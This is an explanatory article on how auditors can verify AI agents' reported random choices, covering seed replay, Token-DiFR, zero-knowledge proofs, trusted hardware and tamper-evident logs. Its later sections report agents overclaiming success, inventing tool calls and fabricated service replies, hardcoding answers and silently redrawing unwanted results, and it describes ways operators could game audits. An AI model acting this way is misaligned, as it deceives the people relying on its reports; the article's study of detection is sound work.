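Deterministic output can also slow the server for other users. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request for deterministic output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper's alternative is to generate text quickly, check it afterwards and roll back any part that differs from the standard result. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the size and shape of the batch. The result then stays the same when the other requests in the batch change, but it may still differ in a batch of another size.

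The slowdown from deterministic inference is shrinking. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that this invariance is lost when the software switches between them. By fixing the few values that control which kernel runs, they kept the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times normal, compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

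A deterministic mode that works for one model may not work for another. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires the logits to agree to the last bit at every position when the model, set-up, prompt and sampler state are the same. vLLM's mode passed every comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, but for Gemma 3 4B, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced mismatches in all four kinds of test. One test compared the logits from writing a reply token by token with the logits from reading the finished reply in one pass. With one vLLM set-up, only 5 of 384 pairs matched. This matters for audits because reading a finished reply is much faster than generating it again.

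Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch is not necessarily a bug for the software's intended use. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved that, under stated assumptions, its scheduling and kernels keep the logits the same. Vosti ran faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

### Token-DiFR

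An auditor who cannot copy the provider's exact hardware and software needs a check that tolerates small differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It relies on a sampling method that many programs already use, in which the software adds seeded noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total.

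1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, the numerical precision, the temperature, any filters that remove unlikely tokens, the seed, and the method of turning the seed into noise.
2. For each token of the reply, the provider's software generates a noise value for every entry in the vocabulary. It multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the logits and outputs the token with the highest total.
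3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
4. The auditor regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token should have won at each position.
5. The auditor records the gap between the winner's total and the total of the token in the reply, with a cap on very large gaps. A token that the filters should have removed counts as a very large gap.
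6. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

In symbols, if ℓ is a logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature, the gap for a reported token r when the auditor's winner is w is

gap = (ℓ_w + T × g_w) − (ℓ_r + T × g_r)

Suppose three tokens have the logits 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the noise values are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 1 the totals are 1.8, 2.4 and 0.6, so the second token is selected. If the provider reported the second token, the gap is 0. If it reported the first, the gap is 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, even though the first token has the highest logit.

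The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its assigned probability. To generate one value, the software takes a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u). In the example, the three tokens win 55%, 33% and 12% of the time over many seeds. With one known seed, the winner is almost certain, because a rounding difference can change it only if the top two totals are nearly equal.

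This approach also stops early differences from spreading. In the Feynman experiment, replies could drift apart after a single token changed. In Token-DiFR, the auditor judges each token given the provider's own preceding text, so a mismatch at one position doesn't cause another at the next.

### How well Token-DiFR detects a wrong seed

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per reply. The reference set-up was vLLM on an H200 GPU at temperature 1. They also ran honest versions on older A100 GPUs, on groups of four GPUs, and with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. Other versions had a deliberate fault, such as the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 or a compressed copy of the model. The table gives the share of tokens that matched the auditor's choice, with the average gap in brackets.

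| Model | Honest runs | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% (0.00) | 76% (0.51) |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% (0.00) | 79% (0.38) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95–100% (0.00–0.06) | 85% (0.27) |

A wrong seed still matches on most tokens because much ordinary text is predictable. After "New York", for example, the model may be so nearly certain of the next word that almost any seed gives the same result. The evidence comes from positions where another token was reasonably likely. Even there, two unrelated seeds can agree by chance, as they do about 75% of the time when a model gives heads an 85% chance in a coin flip.

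The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens scores higher than an honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with the wrong seed, the AUC was 0.87 with 10 tokens, 0.98 with 30, 0.9999 with 100 and 1.0 with 300. A reply that contains only five claim numbers may have about a dozen tokens, so an auditor would usually need several replies to be confident.

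One large gap proves little. In the honest runs of Qwen3-8B, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.2. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on an A100 and the researchers checked its output on an H200, about one token in 100 had a gap above 0.6, the size of the gap in the worked example.

Mixed hardware made little difference for the two smaller models but weakened the test for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its match rate fell from about 99.9% with identical equipment to 97% on the A100 and 95% with Hugging Face's software, so the reported figure of more than 98% doesn't hold for every honest set-up. With a threshold that allowed for different GPUs, the standard test could no longer detect the temperature of 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens, but it still detected wrong seeds reliably.

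Averaging can also hide a rare fault. One experiment used a sampler altered to ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose evenly between the top two. The average gap did not reveal this in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the threshold allowed for different GPUs. A version of the test that counts only the most extreme gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A single altered selection among thousands of honest tokens would be even harder to find, because a test on that many tokens assesses the batch as a whole, not each reply.

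The auditor also has to know how the provider's software uses the seed, because the same seed can give different tokens in different programs. Some programs, including some of Hugging Face's, draw one number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose share of the range contains it. With the odds from the worked example, a draw of 0.6 would pick the second token, whose share runs from 0.55 to 0.88. Karvonen and colleagues describe a version of the test for this method. They did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

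Even a perfect result shows only that the model would produce the reported text with that seed, not that each claim was equally likely to be picked. If the model is more likely to pick claim 17, the replay reproduces that bias. If the model compares the claims in its reasoning, chooses five and then writes "I picked at random", the replay reproduces that false statement too.

### Why activation fingerprints do not check the draw

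A provider can also record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its logits, while it writes. There are thousands for each token, so sending them all to an auditor would be impractical. In Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues propose in the same paper, the provider uses a random projection to compress them into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. The auditor runs the trusted model on the same text, computes its own fingerprints with the same projection, and measures how far apart the two sets are.

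Fingerprints are far more sensitive than tokens to changes in the model. When the provider used a heavily compressed copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, fingerprints from two tokens were enough for an AUC above 0.999, while Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens. Compression is a likely way for a provider to cut costs, and to fake the right fingerprints the provider would have to run the full model anyway.

But the fingerprints depend on the text and the model, not on how anyone chose the text. An operator could write down five claim numbers by hand, run the correct model on that text and record the fingerprints. They would match the auditor's perfectly, although the model never selected the claims. The experiments with a wrong seed confirm this limit. When the researchers capped false alarms at 1%, the AUC stayed at about 0.51 for 1 to 16 tokens.

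### Seeds at commercial providers

Token-DiFR requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can use it only on open models. A closed provider can run the test on its own traffic, but outsiders must trust its account unless the provider can prove the computation cryptographically. Some providers offer customers a seed setting, which lets them send the same request twice with the same seed and compare the replies.

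OpenAI offers a seed setting in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which developers use its models. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* described the seed as a beta feature. The company makes a "best effort" to return the same result for the same seed and settings but does not guarantee it. In *Advanced usage*, OpenAI promises "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. Each reply also includes a system fingerprint, which identifies the server configuration. According to OpenAI, this configuration may change a few times a year, and replies can differ even when the fingerprint stays the same. If the fingerprint changes between the draw and the replay, a different result is weak evidence of cheating.

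It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the seed setting. A user on OpenAI's forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in Chat Completions and that its newer Responses interface has no seed. On its reference page, OpenAI did not mark the seed as deprecated but recommended Responses for new projects.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service, offers a similar best-effort feature and labels it a preview. It warns that replies are generally less repeatable when the customer allows longer output.

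None of these offers lets customers compute the noise or the logits themselves. The provider runs both the original request and the repeat, so a match is evidence only if the customer trusts the provider. Operators who run an open model themselves can compute both the noise and the logits, since vLLM and SGLang accept a seed for each request and their sampling code is public.

An auditor can test without a seed whether another company's server is running the right open model by setting the temperature to 0. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues did this with five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what those companies advertised. The other three diverged more, and for two of them an older chat message format probably explained much of the difference. This check does not cover random choices, because temperature 0 removes the randomness.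 A dishonest provider could also pass it by using the right model only for requests at that setting.

### Who chose the seed

Because a replay starts from the logged seed, it cannot show how that seed was chosen. An operator could try different seeds until one selects claim 17, then log only that seed. The replay would succeed because the logged seed did produce the reported draw.

The operator can even choose all five claims by hand and then find a seed that produces them. Many generators accept 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion, or roughly 6,500 for each of the 658,008 possible selections. A familiar seed such as 42 looks less suspicious than 2,918,403,377, but an operator can try plenty of other familiar numbers, including 0, 1, 123, today's date and the number of the first claim.

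Machine learning researchers know this problem from their own experiments, where the seed affects the results of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the group averages, as if the groups had used different methods. They also noted that it was not uncommon for researchers to run several trials and report only the best few.

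Picard (2021), in the ironically titled *Torch.manual_seed(3407) Is All You Need*, tested up to 10,000 seeds on an image-recognition task. Most seeds gave similar accuracy, but the best beat the worst by nearly two percentage points, which is enough to make an ordinary method look like an advance. Anyone who reruns the code with the published seed will get the published score, so a successful replication does not show whether a researcher tried many seeds and reported the best. Bethard (2022), in *We Need to Talk About Random Seeds*, reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. One such use is fixing a single seed to make a result replicable, which hides how much the result depends on that seed.

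To rule out a search for a favorable draw, the seed has to come from someone other than the operator or from a source nobody can predict, such as a randomness beacon. When a model makes the choice by writing tokens, the auditor also has to fix the prompt in advance, because the noise depends on a token's position in the reply. Otherwise, the operator could get a new draw from the same seed by asking for a sentence of explanation before the five numbers.

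## Showing that the stated rule produced the result

An agent might tell the company that it followed a rule, such as picking the five largest claims, or discarding every claim under $100 and drawing five at random from the rest. A replay can confirm the random draw, but the auditor still has to check whether the agent applied the reported rule to the right claims, and whether anyone chose the rule after seeing which claims it would select.

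The Princeton post on airport searches shares its title, *Accountable Algorithms*, with a 2017 law review article by Kroll and colleagues, which sets a standard for such reports. They call it procedural regularity. It means that the people affected by a decision know that everyone went through the same procedure, and that nobody designed the procedure to disadvantage them in particular. Kroll and colleagues derive the standard from due process in US law and list four things that software can guarantee:

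1. The same rule produced every decision.
2. The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
3. The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
4. No interested party controls any random input.

Publishing the source code is not enough. Some rules have to stay secret, such as a tax authority's warning signs of evasion, which lose their value once evaders know them. Reviewers can also miss deliberate flaws. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, for instance by miscounting votes. The operator may also run a different program from the one it published. According to Kroll and colleagues, officials in many US jurisdictions have used updated voting software in place of the version that inspectors had certified.

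### Zero-knowledge proofs

For a secret rule, Kroll and colleagues suggest separate commitments to the rule, the inputs and the decision. These fix all three but don't show that applying the rule to the inputs gives the decision. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing anything else. For example, two millionaires can use such a proof to find out who is richer without disclosing their wealth.

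A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose the company claims to know a secret number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The secret is 10, and the company proves that it knows the number as follows.

1. It picks a random number, say 6, squares it and sends the auditor the remainder after division by 77, which is 36.
2. The auditor tosses a coin and asks either for the random number or for the random number multiplied by the secret.
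3. The company answers 6 or 60.
4. The auditor checks that 6² gives 36, or that 60² leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23, which is 58.

A company that doesn't know the secret can prepare for either question but not both, so each round has a 50% chance of catching the company. It would pass 20 rounds less than once in a million attempts. The auditor learns nothing about the secret, because each answer alone looks like a random number. A real proof would replace 77 with a number too large to factor.

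To prove something about a program, the prover writes every step as an equation between committed numbers. The random questions test combinations of these equations, and a single false step will almost certainly make the test fail. Most systems compute the questions by hashing the prover's messages, so an auditor who took no part in the process can check the finished proof at any time.

The company could therefore commit to a secret fraud-scoring rule on Monday and prove on Friday that this rule selected the five claims. If someone challenges the selection, a court can order the company to open the commitments. The company can also prove facts about the rule, such as that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. But the proof does not show that the rule is a good one. Kroll and colleagues similarly warn that verified software matches its specification even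 if the specification is unlawful.

### The diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the diversity visa lottery, in which the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrants a year the right to live in the country. The department groups applicants by region, puts each group in random order and takes winners from the top. In 2012, it announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants suspect that the US government favours certain people, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who see the visa as a reward for secret collaboration.

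Publishing everything would not settle these suspicions. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. The department also can't publish applicants' names, because they may not want others to know they applied. If it published record numbers instead, officials could wait for the draw and assign the winning numbers to people they favoured.

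Under the proposed redesign, the department would publish a commitment to its source code long before the lottery, and another to all the applications. The random seed would combine a value the department published earlier, a value from a public ceremony or independent organisations, and data from the application. Including the application data prevents officials from working out the sequence of random numbers and then processing applications in an order that helps a favoured applicant. Kroll and colleagues cite a case of insider cheating in which an employee of a US lottery association installed software on the drawing system and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

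After the draw, the department would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications, gave the announced results. An oversight body would check separately that the software follows the law. Applicants could then verify the lottery without seeing one another's data.

The article acknowledges one gap in the redesign. The department could add invented applications and, if one won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Proving that the list contains only real applicants is difficult, and the article refers readers to research on secure voting for methods. A company could similarly pad its list with dummy expense claims, which would reduce the chance that the draw selects a real one.

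### Code, hardware or proof

Trusted hardware is another way to keep a program private. The chip runs the program in an isolated area, computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation. The auditor checks that the hash matches an approved program's hash, so someone must still examine the approved program beforehand.

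Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that attestation moves the auditor's trust to the chip vendor. The vendor's keys and firmware must be secure, and the chip must resist side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Song also rules out a receipt that the provider signs itself, because the provider is the party under suspicion.

| Route | What the auditor sees | Whom or what the auditor trusts | Main drawback |
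|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the disclosed code | The code, the inputs and any seed | Nobody else, if the operator fixed them all in advance | No secrecy |
| Trusted hardware | A signed hash of the program, and the result | The chip vendor and whoever approved the program | Works only on certain chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitments, the result and the proof | The cryptography and, in some systems, whoever generated the setup values | Proofs are slow to produce |

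When the rule is ordinary code and secrecy doesn't matter, the auditor's simplest option is to rerun it. For example, if the agent reports that it picked the five largest claims, the auditor can sort the list by size and compare the top five with the agent's picks.

### Checking the odds of a loot box

Loot boxes are items in video games that players buy without knowing what they contain. Apple's app store has required games to publish the odds since 2017, but players can't easily check them. One player of the Taiwanese version of *Lineage M* spent more than US$140,000 and won an item in 11 of 475 attempts, or 2.3%, though the company had stated odds of 10%. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission found from internal records that the true odds were 5% and fined the company.

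*Verifying Loot-box Probability Without Source-code Disclosure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check such odds while the company keeps its program secret. The method treats the loot box as a function that takes a random number and other inputs, such as the player's number of earlier attempts, and returns a win or a loss. The company publishes a functional commitment, which fixes the function without revealing it. The company can then prove what the function returns for any input.

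One version uses polynomials. Suppose the secret function is f(x) = x² + 3 and the company reports that f(2) = 7. Subtracting 7 from f(x) gives x² − 4, which divides exactly by x − 2. If the company had falsely reported 8, dividing x² − 5 by x − 2 would leave a remainder of −1. The company proves that the division is exact by showing that x − 2 times the quotient equals f(x) − 7 at a secret point encoded in public setup values. Players see neither the function nor the quotient. Anyone who learned the secret point could forge proofs, so players have to trust that whoever generated the setup values destroyed the point.

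The first of two protocols checks the published odds.

1. The company publishes its commitment, names a future output of a randomness beacon, and publishes a rule for turning that output into test inputs.
2. Players can contribute random numbers to the beacon, a design called HeadStart. It uses a delay function, so its output is unpredictable if at least one contributor is honest.
3. When the output appears, the company runs the function on the test inputs and publishes every result with a proof.
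4. Anyone can check the proofs and test whether the share of wins is too low for the published odds.

If a company claims odds of 3% and the true odds are 1.5%, players need 653 results for an 80% chance of detecting the false claim. In 100 trials of that size, Wang and colleagues detected it 85 times. They detected it 96 times when the true odds were 1%, but only 51 times when the true odds were 2%.

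The other protocol is for when a player opens a box and can't wait for a beacon. The company starts with a secret number, hashes it repeatedly and gives the player the last hash. For each box, the player sends a fresh random number, and the company combines it with the previous hash in the chain to form the function's random input. The player can't predict that hash, and the company can't change it because hashing it has to give the value that the player already holds. The company returns the hash, the result and a proof that the committed function produced it.

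The company still sees the result first and could blame a fault if it dislikes it, as in the coin-flipping protocols. Wang and colleagues assume that it won't. A test on random inputs can also miss a rule that lowers the odds for a few players. Wang and colleagues suggest letting players test their own accounts without paying, but limiting the number of tests, because too many results could reveal the function. For the expense claims, random tests could just as easily miss a secret rule that spares one manager.

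The scheme suits only very small functions. Wang and colleagues found the running times practical for polynomials of degree 100 to 200, which correspond to about 30 to 60 logic gates (the basic operations of a digital circuit). They also tried a more general kind of functional commitment on a three-bit calculation, which took four to five times as long. The available software for it was incomplete and did not yet fully hide the function.

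### Proofs for language models

A language model with 32 billion weights performs roughly 32 billion multiplications for each token. Early systems for proving such computations were slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama 2 13B. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply one token at a time would take about 41 days. Some newer systems are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 526 seconds for 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019.

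The latest systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, but it was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token. An auditor can check the proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, without the weights.

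Sable also covers random sampling. The auditor supplies a random number, and the system hashes it with the model's commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings to produce the seed. The proof shows that this seed and this model gave this reply, so the operator can't search for a seed that gives the result it wants and present that result as a normal draw. The operator could still refuse to answer until the auditor sends a number that gives the desired result, so Solberg suggests that auditors count refusals.

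These guarantees apply to an integer version of the model. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding can vary between runs, so Solberg made every step use exact integer arithmetic. On a standard test text, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider that serves the original model and runs Sable afterwards therefore proves only what the integer version would have written.

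Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. An auditor with those weights and a suitable GPU could rerun the integer model using a fraction of the computation the proof takes. The proof therefore mainly helps auditors who lack the hardware, and they must be allowed to see the prompt and the reply because the check requires both.

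Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, does hide the weights. It can prove replies from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Solberg, whose own system competes with it, writes that FlashProve by default checks a single token, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, so FlashProve could help show that the right model was running, but not that a model's random pick was fair. Song estimates that it takes 71 to 93 times as much computing as having the model read the same text.

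Song's design, FlashProve-Next, lets the provider keep its ordinary arithmetic and, after each reply, proves a random sample of the computation and of the generated tokens. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work, and would still allow one altered claim number in a 20-token reply. Song also leaves out of scope a provider that keeps changing its own random input until it likes the reply, which is a serious omission for an auditor of random choices.

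### Proving only some of the layers

Another way to reduce the work is to prove only part of the model's computation. Lim and Yong's system (*Seal, Then Sample*, 2026) divides the computation into chunks, each about half of a model layer, and commits to the numbers passed between chunks before randomly selecting which chunks to prove. It always proves the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the reply. Both authors work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the method in a commercial network.

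The savings were measured on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 47 chunks. The last column gives the chance that the sample includes a particular false chunk in the middle.

| Chunks selected at random | Chunks proved, including the ends | Time | Chance of checking the false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 63 s | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159 s | 4% |
| 5 | 7 | 277 s | 11% |
| 10 | 12 | 325 s | 22% |
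| 45 | 47 | 1,256 s | 100% |

The largest test used Llama 2 70B with room for only eight tokens. The prover took 1,259 seconds to commit to all 163 chunks and prove five of them. Running the integer version of the model took much longer, bringing the total to 13.9 hours. Three of the five chunks were drawn at random from the 161 that remained after setting aside the other two, so a single false chunk among those 161 had a 1.9% chance of being checked.

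The operator can falsify a chunk that is not proved. For example, to make the reply name claim 18 instead of 17, it can invent inputs to the last chunk that lead to 18, then compute that chunk correctly. The proofs of the first and last chunks are then valid. Only the second-to-last chunk is false, and a sample of three has a 1.9% chance of including it. Lim and Yong calculate that if every reply is audited and only one chunk is false, the penalty for cheating would have to exceed 54 times the gain to deter a provider that cares only about money.

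Even this small chance of detection disappears if the provider can influence the sample. In the basic version, the system selects the chunks by hashing the provider's commitments. The provider can see which chunks it will have to prove and, if the sample includes a false one, change a number and try again. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in a test with GPT-2. With the Llama 2 70B settings and one false chunk, a provider would need 1.02 attempts on average. Full proofs also use a hash to choose their questions, but a false proof is so unlikely to pass that retrying is impractical.

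To prevent these retries, someone outside the provider has to accept one set of commitments and only then supply the random challenge, for instance from a beacon. Lim and Yong built the software for this but not the service that would accept and record the commitments. They ran their speed tests without that service and used setup values they had generated themselves. Such values are fine for measuring time but not for security.

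The system is also not zero-knowledge. It covers only models that always output the most likely token, so it cannot check a model's random choice even if it proves every chunk. The integer version of TinyLlama produced the same next token as the original about 85% of the time.

### When the rule is in the prompt

A complete proof that a model ran correctly does not show that it followed its instructions. In Kroll and colleagues' scheme, commitment A contains the rule as a program. When a language model applies the rule, A instead contains the model's weights, and the rule is a sentence in the prompt, which is among the inputs in B. The proof then shows that these weights turned this prompt into this reply, which would be true even if the model had misread or ignored the rule.

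Suppose a model is prompted to pick the five largest claims but leaves out the third largest because a note on it mentions a senior manager. The proof is still valid, because the model did produce that list. The auditor would find the error by sorting the claims, which takes no cryptography.

For many rules, the auditor can't work out the correct answer independently. If the prompt asks for five claims that look unusual, a proof or a rerun can confirm which claims the model picked, but not whether it picked them because they looked unusual. If the prompt asks for a random choice, a proof, like a replay, can confirm what the model chose, but the model's own odds can still be uneven.

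An agent may also follow its rule by calling a random number generator and using the number it returns. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not prove that such tool results are true. The number enters the computation as text, so the proof would be just as valid if the operator had typed it in. To check where the number came from, the auditor needs a record of the call itself.

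## Comparing the report with a record the agent cannot edit

An agent can report a tool call it never made. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code to generate a random prime number, although it had no tool for running code. A list of the model's tool calls would have refuted the claim, because it would have contained no such call.

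Later models still misreport their work. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores its Claude 5 models on false completion claims and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding work. The paper distinguishes ordinary hallucination, which conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, from overclaiming, which conflicts with the agent's own tool records that are available to the model when it writes the report.

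### Methods that agents report but never use

Research agents have to describe their methods in writing, which gives auditors plenty to check. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight combinations of model and agent software. A separate judging agent then compared each of the 800 reports with the code, logs and data behind it. In 72.1% of runs the code differed from the stated method, and in 60.5% the report contained claims that the judge could not trace to anything the agent had run.

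In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two historical texts, one stressing environment and the other heredity. It reported a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 environmental annotations in the first text and 14 assertions about heredity in the second. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one text and 11 for the other, with scores assigned by the agent. A model that graded the work without comparing the report with the code gave it full marks.

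Reading the code is not always enough either. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, an agent had to search for the best of many possible configurations. It submitted a program that contained a real search but ran it only if someone turned on a setting that was off by default. Otherwise the program printed an answer the agent had stored beforehand. A comment in the code explained this, but a reader who skipped the comment would have had to trace which part of the program ran. Similarly, a program can contain a call to a random number generator and never execute it.

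The two percentages are approximate. Fei and colleagues compared the judging agent with human experts on 50 runs. The agent found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, while a model that read only the transcript found 63.5%. Fei and colleagues did not report accuracy for each type of failure.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on 33 tasks. Each task deliberately included an obstacle, such as an empty data file, that an honest agent would have to disclose. Three of the 11 types of obstacle concern the procedure an agent claims to have followed, and each type had 21 runs.

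| Trap | What the agent does wrong | Runs with misconduct | Runs with misconduct or flawed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification downgrade | Uses a simpler method and claims to have met the requirements | 1 | 1 |
| Constraint violation | Replaces a required tool or protocol without disclosing it | 7 | 20 |
| Hallucinated steps | Invents steps that the source material does not contain | 5 | 13 |

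One constraint task required a call to an outside AI service but supplied no access key. Qwen invented a complete reply from the service, including a message number and usage statistics, and wrote up its analysis as if the call had succeeded. Six of the seven models replaced a required call with a mock one, although Yang and colleagues found no misconduct by Claude, GPT or DeepSeek on the constraint tasks. So an auditor who finds what looks like a tool's output among the agent's files can't assume the tool produced it.

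The operator's instructions also affect what the agent discloses. In tasks with missing data, the original prompt forbade the agent to stop or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed those instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% of runs to 3.2%. The share of runs that completed the task with synthetic data hardly changed, going from 57.1% to 55.6%. An auditor who finds a false report should therefore read the prompt before blaming the model.

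### How a tamper-evident log works

Anyone who can write to an ordinary log file can change it. If the agent can, the log is no better evidence than the agent's report. A tamper-evident log keeps the recorder outside the agent's control and links the entries so that later changes can be detected.

*What Happened in There?*, a post on audit trails for agents, describes how to keep the log separate from the agent. A trusted program, the supervisor, starts the agent inside a sandbox, which limits the files and services it can reach. When the agent tries to open a file, the core of the operating system intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor, which allows or refuses it and logs it. The agent cannot open the log, inspect the supervisor or share memory with it, so it can add to the log only by taking actions that the supervisor records.

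This works only if every action must pass through the supervisor. An agent that can replace the program that runs its tools can act without leaving an entry, or leave a false one. Security engineers also want such a component to be small enough to verify completely.

The recorder then links and signs the entries.

1. It hashes the first entry.
2. It hashes each later entry together with the hash before it, so that hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).
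3. It signs the latest hash with a secret key that it keeps outside the agent's environment.
4. The auditor later recomputes all the hashes from the entries and checks the signature.

Suppose a log has 100 entries and someone changes the tenth. Its hash and the 90 after it all change, and the last hash no longer matches the signature. Without a signature, linking the hashes would offer little protection, because whoever changed the entry could recompute all 91 in an instant.

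Some logs use the same secret key to make and check hashes. An auditor who can check such a log could also forge entries, so a dispute between the auditor and the operator would be hard to settle. With public-key signatures, the auditor can check entries but not forge them.

The links also don't show whether entries are missing from the end of the log. If someone deletes entries 61 to 100 and presents the signed hash of entry 60, the shorter log passes every check. The auditor therefore needs to get the final hash or the number of entries from another source.

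Many systems arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree instead of a single chain. With eight entries, the recorder hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these with entry 3 and should get the signed root. The company can therefore show the auditor one draw without revealing everything else its agents did. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes.

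### What the auditor looks for

Suppose the agent reports that it picked claims 4, 9, 23, 30 and 38 at random, and the log contains these entries:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:05 | Read the list of claims | 40 claims |
| 12:00:21 | Draw five claims with Python's generator | 2, 17, 19, 26, 33 |
| 12:00:48 | Draw five claims with Python's generator | 4, 9, 23, 30, 38 |
| 12:01:10 | Send the report | 4, 9, 23, 30, 38 |
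| 12:01:30 | Open claims for inspection | 4, 9, 23, 30, 39 |

The auditor first looks for a call to a random number generator. If there is none, the agent wrote the numbers itself, and the probability of each number depended on the model. Here there are two calls, and the output of the second matches the report. An auditor who stopped at the match would miss the first draw, which selected claim 17 and which the agent discarded.

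An agent might make a second call because the first one crashed or used the wrong list, not because it wanted a better result. The log should then show an error, but in this example it shows a complete and usable selection. The agent had also read the claims before the first draw, so it could have known which ones it wanted to avoid.

One call can contain many draws, so counting the calls is not enough. An agent can write a short program that keeps drawing until claim 17 is absent and prints only the last selection. The log would show a single call with an ordinary result. To catch this, the auditor needs the code the agent ran as well as the name of the tool. If the code shows that the agent set the seed itself, the auditor can also replay the draw.

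The time of the call matters most when the output needs interpretation, as in the clock experiment. The log can show that the agent chose its rule beforehand only if the agent wrote the rule down in an earlier entry.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the next action used the output. In the example, the agent drew and reported claim 38 but opened claim 39. Such failures are easy to miss when every recorded step succeeds. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the false claims it examined in agents' reports overstated the success of the task. In one case, an agent raised a program's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show all the findings. The agent had made the change, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. In another case,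 the agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the work somewhere other than where the user was waiting for it.

A mismatch between log and report can also come from the software around the model. Xiao and colleagues point out that this software may summarise or drop a tool's result before the model writes its final report. If the model never receives the result showing that a step failed, its report can be wrong without being a lie. To tell this kind of error from a lie, the auditor needs to know both what the tool returned and what reached the model.

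### Truthgate

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this kind of checking on coding agents. It compared what the agents disclosed with a signed record of what they had done, but it did not involve random draws.

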